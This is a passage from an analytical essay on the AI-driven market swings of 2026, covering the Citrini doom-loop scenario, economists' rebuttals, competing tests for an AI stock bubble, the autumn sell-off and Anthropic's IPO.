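5. Software companies default on private credit loans. The largest is a $5 billion loan to Zendesk, whose customer service software AI agents have made unnecessary.
6. Life insurers turn out to hold many of these loans. Regulators demand more capital from them, and markets crash in November 2027.
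7. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak, and lenders have begun to doubt the mortgages of people with excellent credit records.

This is a doom loop in the strict sense, because each round of job cuts causes the next. The loop depends heavily on who loses their job. In Citrini's figures, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%.

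Yet AI spending doesn't fail in the scenario. Nvidia's revenue keeps setting records, and the hyperscalers keep spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter, because AI replaces wages in their customers' budgets. One company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. AI suppliers gain $15 million a year from the company, while its workers lose $30 million. Even if those workers cut their spending by the full $30 million, and advertisers cut 5 cents of advertising for each dollar of lost sales, advertising companies would lose only $1.5 million.

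So Citrini's scenario supports fear of disruption far more than fear that the spending won't pay off. The second fear becomes stronger if AI is cheap. Elsewhere in the memo, an agent that costs $200 a month does the work of a product manager who earned $180,000 a year. At those prices, replacing $30 million of salaries would bring AI companies only about $400,000 a year. The workers would lose just as much, but almost none of it would reach the companies that paid for the data centers. Citrini never reconciles the two prices, though the hyperscalers' returns depend more on which is closer to the truth than on the size of the recession.

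The shopping agents could also threaten advertising more directly, because ads don't work on an agent that compares every price. Meta and Alphabet could then lose advertisers even if nobody lost a job.

### The market's response

Share prices fell on Monday, 23 February. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip caused partly by "a self-published work of fiction". The Star reported that this work had nearly 10 million views on X within days. An optimistic reply, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* by Michael Bloch of Quiet Capital, had 1.1 million views and hardly moved the market.

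It is hard to tell how much of Monday's fall the essay caused, because IBM's shares crashed the same day over Anthropic's COBOL announcement. The essay may help explain the fall in financial companies' shares that Gong found when studying that announcement. The financial companies in the study included American Express, which Citrini had described as the card company AI would hurt most.

The essay contained no new facts about any company, but investors may still have had reason to react if it made them take seriously a risk they had ignored. The Star's columnist, Jamie McGeever, offered the less flattering explanation that analysts, lawyers and bankers own a lot of shares and also hold the jobs that, according to the essay, will vanish.

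### Economists' objections

Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, wrote the most detailed reply. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that Flight argued AI lowers costs, which lowers prices and lets people buy more with the same income. He also argued that the profits don't vanish, because their owners spend, invest or pay tax on them. In his view, Citrini's crisis would happen only if wages collapsed while the owners of AI spent almost nothing.

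Flight is right that machines don't hoard money, but total spending can fall anyway. Suppose $100 of income moves from workers who would spend $90 of it to shareholders who spend $40. Consumption falls by $50, and total spending falls too unless prices drop or someone invests the difference. Investment in data centers can fill that gap while companies keep building them. If they stopped because the returns were poor, the economy would lose that investment as well as the workers' spending.

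People may also find new things to buy. Flight recalled John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that rising productivity would bring a 15-hour working week. Productivity did rise, but people wanted more goods and services and kept working to pay for them. Citrini answers that AI could do the new jobs too. Past examples can't show whether Citrini is right, because earlier machines could not learn most of the work that displaced people moved into.

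Flight's other main objection was that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies use now. The rising demand would make computing more expensive, until people were cheaper for some tasks. This would slow the job losses and benefit those who already owned data centers. If computing stays cheap, AI can replace more workers, but the companies that built the data centers earn less for each worker replaced.

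Among other economists, Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast, Noah Smith called the scenario "just a scary story", and Mike Konczal used standard macroeconomic models to question its account of who would receive the income, according to Daly's *The Convergence Problem*.

Government policy could break the loop by moving money back to households. Citrini imagines a tax on AI computing that would pay for transfers to displaced workers, but in its scenario Congress argues over the tax while tax receipts fall 12% below forecast. Citrini also claims interest rate cuts wouldn't help, because cheap loans don't make a worker competitive with AI. Rate cuts could still support house building and other spending, even if they didn't bring back lost jobs.

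A milder version of the scenario has a historical precedent. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels. Allen told the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong that a similar pause had begun in Britain and the United States in the early 1970s. If so, workers can fall behind for decades without a crash. If AI caused another such pause, Citrini would be right about who gains from AI but wrong about the spiral.

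### Jobs and spending in 2026

American labor data from early 2026 gave little sign that the loop had started. Flight cited figures from the job site Indeed showing that postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis showing that daily use of AI at work was stable. Overall hiring was weak, as Bank of America had warned, but tariffs, lower immigration and the end of a pandemic hiring spree could explain that without AI.

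These figures don't refute Citrini, which wrote in February 2026 that its feedback loops had not yet begun. In its timeline, job postings fall sharply only in late 2026, and software companies start to default in the third quarter of 2027. But its timeline was already too bleak about software in 2026. It showed shares of threatened companies down 40% to 60%, but the S&P software index was up 5% for the year in early October.

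Citrini came closest on AI spending. The hyperscalers were on course to spend about $700 billion in 2026. That is about $175 billion a quarter, in the middle of the range Citrini had imagined.

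## Whether the AI bubble was bursting

People who said in February 2026 that the AI bubble was bursting could mean that AI shares were overpriced, that their prices had begun a lasting fall, or that the technology would disappoint. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others, though commentators often treated it that way. Shares can stay overpriced for years before they fall, and they can fall for good even if the technology does everything its makers promised. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* gives the usual example of the internet, which has in many ways outgrown even the optimistic forecasts of the 1990s, although many of the favourite shares of that time collapsed.

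Fear of disruption, which makes sense only if AI works, supports the claims about prices but not the claim about the technology. Suppose ten companies compete in a market with room for three winners. A winner will be worth 200 and a loser 20, so the ten companies are worth 740 together. If investors give each company a 50% chance of winning, each is priced at 110 and the total is 1,100. Each price looks reasonable on its own, but together they imply five winners. Once investors notice, the group has to lose about a third of its value, even though AI has succeeded as they expected.

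Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank made roughly this argument in a note that Pringle reported on 16 February. Reid wrote that as recently as October, share prices had implied that almost every technology company would win. He thought the February selling separated winners from losers within technology more realistically, but had gone too far in "old economy" sectors.

### Two tests for a bubble

The investment firm GMO identifies bubbles by price alone. It calls something a bubble when its price, after inflation, is two standard deviations above its long-term trend (Grantham, 2026, *Valuing AI*). A standard deviation measures how much prices typically differ from the trend, so if that is about 20%, the threshold is 40% above the trend. By this test, the American stock market was already in a bubble on 28 January 2026 and had been for a long time.

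The test is clear, but it helps little with timing, because a price can stay above the threshold for years. A price can also leave its old trend for a good reason. GMO studied more than 300 departures from trend and found a few in which the world had changed, including oil after 1970.

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, reached the opposite conclusion within days of Grantham. He defines a bubble as a rise in prices that feeds on itself until people are trading something obviously overvalued. In *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, he looks for four signs of one, which he calls the "Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse".

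| Sign | What Lamont looks for | Evidence in late 2025 | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Prices unreasonably high by historical norms and expert opinion | Price-earnings ratios slightly below those of March 2000 | Plausibly |
| Bubble beliefs | Many investors who think prices are too high but will keep rising | 67% of individual investors in one survey called the market overvalued | Yes |
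| Issuance | Companies selling unusually large amounts of new shares | Companies bought back about $500 billion more than they sold | No |
| Inflows | Unusually many new investors | More buying by American individuals and by foreigners | Yes |

Lamont gives extra weight to overvaluation and issuance because they are easier to measure. Issuance matters because managers know their own company better than outsiders do, and they have reason to sell new shares when they think the stock is overpriced and buy shares back when they think it is underpriced. Net issuance over the previous year (shares issued minus shares bought back) was more than 5% of the market's value at the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000, compared with −0.9% in November 2025. Acadian's *Bubble Watch, Part 1* acknowledges that the signal is noisy because managers can be wrong and companies sell shares for many other reasons.

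Lamont also distinguishes overbuilding from a bubble. He told Fortune (2026) that the hyperscalers might well be building too many data centers, but called the spending a "rational gamble", like drilling for oil. By his definition, investors could be right to fear that the spending wouldn't pay off even if there was no bubble.

Shares were expensive in early 2026, though less so than in the worst historical cases. A common measure, the CAPE ratio, divides share prices by the average of ten years of inflation-adjusted earnings. Lamont put it at 40, compared with 45 at the dot-com peak and over 90 in Japan in the late 1980s. The BIS found in March that price-earnings ratios for the broader market were approaching dot-com levels, but that those of the big technology companies were comparatively lower. These lower ratios count against a bubble in the big AI spenders in particular, but less than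 they seem to, because most of the depreciation on those companies' AI investment had yet to be deducted from their earnings.

### What commentators expected in February

Bank of America's American strategists expected an "AI air pocket" later in 2026. An aircraft normally recovers from the sudden drop an air pocket causes, so the phrase suggests a sharp fall but not necessarily a lasting one. Lichtenberg connected the forecast to the strains in hyperscalers' bonds and private credit. The bank's European strategists also thought that investors had priced in American productivity growth of almost 3% a year, which AI might not deliver. Their doubt was partly about how much AI would raise productivity, whereas most of February's other arguments were about who would profit from it.

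Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus finance professor at Wharton, welcomed the selling. He thought investors were "asking the right questions" about how soon $200 billion of spending would pay off and whether any company could keep its lead. He expected the market's leading shares to keep changing while AI's long-term growth continued.

Ed Yardeni, who runs an economic research firm, worried about how fast AI was progressing. AI can write code, including the code for new AI, so each generation of products quickly makes the last one obsolete. Yardeni thought this applied to AI chips and models as well as ordinary software. If so, faster progress could make the spending on AI less profitable. In the earlier illustration, cutting the life of servers from five years to three raised the revenue data centers needed by about 40%.

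On 13 February, Dan Ives of Wedbush called the software selloff a "generational opportunity" to buy and named Salesforce, ServiceNow and Microsoft, which were then down 27%, 29% and 16% for the year (Bove, 2026, *Investor Dan Ives says the tech selloff that has been spooking markets*). He argued that AI would hurt these companies at first but eventually help them, because they had decades of customer data and their customers' trust. David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, called the selling "too broad".

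By the end of the month, Jamie McGeever was warning in The Star of an "AI doom bubble". Technology shares had become almost as cheap, relative to expected earnings over the next year, as shares in companies that sell food and household goods. Walmart was more expensive on this measure than Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia. McGeever concluded that either the fear or the earlier optimism was excessive, and that it was "probably a bit of both". The comparison is useful, but it relies on analysts' profit forecasts, which investors who feared disruption doubted.

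The following month, the Kent Clark Center, which regularly polls finance professors, asked its panel whether an AI productivity boom over the next five years would substantially reduce the current valuations of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% of the answers were "uncertain", 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. Anil Kashyap, a panel member, thought the Citrini scenario had large organizations reacting far faster than they can. The poll did not ask about a bubble. It gives some support to those who thought the selling of insurers and wealth managers was overdone, but most of the experts were uncertain.

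### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Optimists in February often pointed to the DeepSeek scare of January 2025 as a precedent. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares that episode with the July 2026 release of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Both models came close to the best American ones, and anyone could download them.

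DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, which analysts later doubted. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Kimi K3 was much closer in price to its rivals. Running a standard set of tests on Kimi K3 cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 was about half as fast.

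| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI lab) | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI lab) | No data | −17.1% |

The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies fell the most: Nvidia in 2025, and in 2026 two Chinese labs that sold similar models and had little else to sell. Large Chinese companies with their own AI labs, such as Alibaba and Tencent, hardly fell. Taboga argues that DeepSeek changed what investors thought AI would cost to produce, while Kimi K3 only added one more supplier at roughly the existing price.

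This is plausible, but other news makes it hard to test. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July, chip shares were also falling generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again, so some of Nvidia's 4.6% loss may have had nothing to do with Kimi. Taboga warns that the figures aren't upper limits on the effect of each release either, because good news in the same few days could have offset part of it. The same problem affects any attempt to attribute a fall in February 2026 to that day's product launch.

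Stocks recovered from the DeepSeek fall because people used far more AI as it became cheaper. Weekly usage on OpenRouter grew 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. With that much growth, total spending on tokens falls only if the average price drops by more than 99%. OpenRouter was attracting new customers, so its figures exaggerate the growth of AI use as a whole. But Nvidia's sales also grew, from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

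The precedent therefore eases only the fear of wasted spending. Growing use of AI benefits companies that sell chips and computing power, but it doesn't reassure shareholders of software companies whose products AI might replace, and may even make their position worse.

### Prices from spring to September

AI shares as a group did not begin a lasting fall in February. Software shares kept falling until 10 April, but chip shares rose sharply that month. In May alone, the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix gained 87.8% and 78.6%, according to Lichtenberg's *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm* (2026).

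These gains alarmed Lamont. He measured how widely monthly returns varied among individual shares around the world. The spread was about 15% in April and 15.6% in May, twice the average since 1995. It had been higher in only two months, December 1999 and February 2000, both near the peak of the dot-com bubble.

He was also uneasy about profit forecasts. Analysts expected the earnings of S&P 500 companies to grow by 20.2% a year over the long term, more than the 18.6% they had expected in 2000. Since 1985 they had predicted 13% on average, but companies had delivered about 7%. Five years of 20.2% growth would multiply earnings by 2.5, compared with 1.4 for five years of 7% growth. Investors who paid for 20.2% growth and got 7% would then have 44% less profit than they expected.

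Even so, Lamont did not call it a bubble in June. He thought the swings could also be a reasonable response to real changes in profits.

Over the weekend of 12–13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and slower development of new models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. On Monday morning the Philadelphia chip index fell almost 6%, while the hyperscalers Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each gained between 1% and 2%. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson said that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell.

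This reaction suggests that in February investors valued the hyperscalers' existing data centers but worried about the cost of building more. If they had thought AI was useless, news of a slowdown would have been bad for everyone involved. But this was only one morning, and oil prices and interest rates were also rising.

### The fall from October to December

The S&P 500 first passed 7,000 in late January and reached its record on 6 October. Its later losses imply that the record was between about 7,680 and 7,970. By then, people who warned of a crash had been wrong many times. *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* (Ma, 2026), published on 17 October, took its title from Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus, who was asking how many warnings had proved wrong over three years. But he thought that rising interest rates would eventually stop the riskiest AI companies from borrowing.

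The next earnings reports went badly for the biggest spenders. Alphabet's shares fell about 12% on 29 October, their worst day on record, after it reported a deeper cash shortfall. Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling new shares. But Microsoft still had positive free cash flow and reported strong cloud growth. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reported that Yardeni now thought scarcer money would be healthy for the boom because companies would waste less of it, and that he saw further falls as chances to buy.

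Most of the broad market's losses came in the week ending Friday, 20 November. *美股收盘* (2026), a Chinese market report from 财联社, gives the closing levels and weekly changes, from which the previous Friday's levels can be calculated.

| Index | 13 November (calculated) | 20 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7,561 | 6,910 | −8.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 25,136 | 22,618 | −10.0% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 52,345 | 48,147 | −8.0% |

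The S&P 500 fell 3.7% on the Friday alone, leaving it more than 10% below its record, which investors call a correction (NPR, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026). The Nasdaq 100 closed 20% below its high, the usual threshold for a bear market. Both Nasdaq indexes had lost all their gains for the year. Nvidia had fallen for seven weeks in a row and lost 46% of its value.

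In *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, Troise and Veiga (2026) reported two main causes of the sell-off. Investors doubted that AI companies' valuations and heavy spending were justified, and the midterm elections had gone well for candidates who wanted to slow data center construction. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners blamed slower construction, fewer sources of money and weak growth in technology profits.

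Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month amid a personal scandal. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week, erasing roughly $900 billion, even though quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $115.8 billion. But Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, put the total loss for companies on the Nasdaq at more than $4 trillion, so over three quarters of it came from companies other than Nvidia.

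Interest rates must have contributed to the fall. The Federal Reserve was raising them, and Lamont estimated that long-term rates after inflation had risen about one percentage point during the year. In the earlier pricing example, adding one point to the discount rate lowers a share's price by 17%, which is more than the S&P 500 had lost. The fall therefore doesn't prove that investors had given up their hopes for AI. The 8% drop in the Dow, which depends less on technology, also suggests a broader cause.

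But rates don't explain the timing. The yield on ten-year government bonds reached 5% on 14 September and was still close to 5% in late November. Between those dates, the S&P 500 rose to a record and then fell.

Croucher thinks investors had turned against how companies were paying for AI, not against AI itself. He compares it with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed heavily to build networks. Demand eventually caught up, but many of the companies that built the networks had gone bankrupt. His explanation fits the reported causes better than disappointment with the technology does. But it is one journalist's interpretation of a single week, and some of the selling was probably panic.

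Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday, 23 November, and the company's shares soared. By 4 December, after another drop, the Nasdaq Composite stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua. That was about 7% above its closing low on 20 November. It is unclear whether the autumn fall will last. Christopher Larkin of E*Trade counted 15 corrections since 1983, only five of which became bear markets.

### Anthropic's share offering and the missing sign

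In February, Lamont had found one sign of a bubble missing, a flood of new shares. He had said that offerings by SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic might bring it. SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record.

By then Lamont had changed his mind. On 18 November, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he put the probability of a bubble at 70% and thought all four signs were now present. American companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares over the past year, or 3.1% of the market's value.

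Most of this figure comes from SpaceX. Lamont's method counts a newly listed company at its full market value, so SpaceX adds $2.2 trillion, although it raised only $75 billion. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about 0.25% of the market. That is small, but still a change from the year before, when companies bought back a net $69 billion. (Lamont's earlier paper gave roughly $500 billion for almost the same period, presumably because he counted differently.) By the full-value method, Anthropic would add another $1.5 trillion and bring the total to about 5% of the market, close to the level of 2000, with nearly all of it coming from these two companies.

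Lamont admitted that one company was "not enough" to make a wave of issuance, but pointed out that a few very large companies now dominate the stock market, so a wave might be concentrated too. The seven largest technology companies provide better evidence. They went from buying back a net $144 billion in the year to November 2024 to issuing a net $276 billion two years later.

Managers may have issued shares because they thought the price was too high, or because they needed cash for data centers. Lamont told Lichtenberg, "I'm not sure. Could be both." If they needed the cash, the new shares support the fear that companies were spending more on AI than they could afford, but are only weak evidence on whether the shares were overpriced.

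Lamont said he would be certain of a bubble if, among other things, Anthropic's offering succeeded and hundreds of smaller companies followed. The offering went very well. Anthropic sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78 (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day (Inquisitr, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The next day they fell 9.1%, to about $88, still 6% above the offer price.

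The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026) presents the offering as another hint that markets were overpriced. But the offering differed in two ways from those Lamont associates with bubbles. Anthropic's cash flow had turned positive in the first half of the year, whereas Lamont had joked that in a bubble a company needs only gullible investors. Anthropic also sold only about 5% of its shares. Owners who were sure the price was far too high would want to sell more, although a market can absorb only so much at once.

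The smaller offerings are a more useful test because no single company can distort the count. The week the Nasdaq fell by a tenth was a bad time for them to start.

### Which February arguments held up

Investors who sold in February because they expected AI shares to fall and stay down missed a large rise. Someone who sold the S&P 500 at 7,000 in late January had missed a gain of at least 10% by October, but could have bought it back for slightly less on 20 November.

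Bank of America's "air pocket" prediction was the best of the forecasts. The fall came late in the year, as the bank had predicted, and with the kind of financing trouble it had pointed to. But the bank's European strategists turned against chip shares too early, in February, just before those shares soared, and investors who followed them then would have missed the gains. It is too soon to know whether the fall was an air pocket or the start of a longer decline.

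Reid correctly predicted that mood would swing widely and that even by the end of 2026 nobody would know who the winners were. Security software stocks fell in February but were among the year's winners by October, while Nvidia, the clearest winner of the boom, lost almost half its value in seven weeks. These reversals also supported Siegel's expectation that the market's leaders would keep changing.

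Yardeni's point about obsolescence has some support for AI models. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. It is too early to tell whether the point holds for chips, because the servers that companies bought in early 2026 haven't yet reached even the three-year life in the pessimistic illustration.

Ives was right about software as a group, at least until October, though buyers first had to hold through the April low. His record is hard to judge because he also told investors not to sell in November, and anyone who always recommends buying will be right whenever prices recover. McGeever's view that both the optimism and the fear had gone too far fits the year's prices better.

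Lamont's test did well in February, when it indicated that there was no bubble yet, and prices rose for most of the next eight months. It was less useful as a warning because his 70% estimate came six weeks after the market's record high, although he had already expressed alarm in June.

None of these price movements is good evidence that the technology disappointed. People attributed the autumn fall to spending, borrowing, interest rates, politics and Nvidia's crisis. Customers were still buying, and the European Central Bank found that the hyperscalers' earnings had so far roughly kept pace with expectations. It is harder to tell whether the shares were overpriced, because the profits that would justify their prices would mostly come after 2026. The forecasts that worried Lamont run until about 2031.
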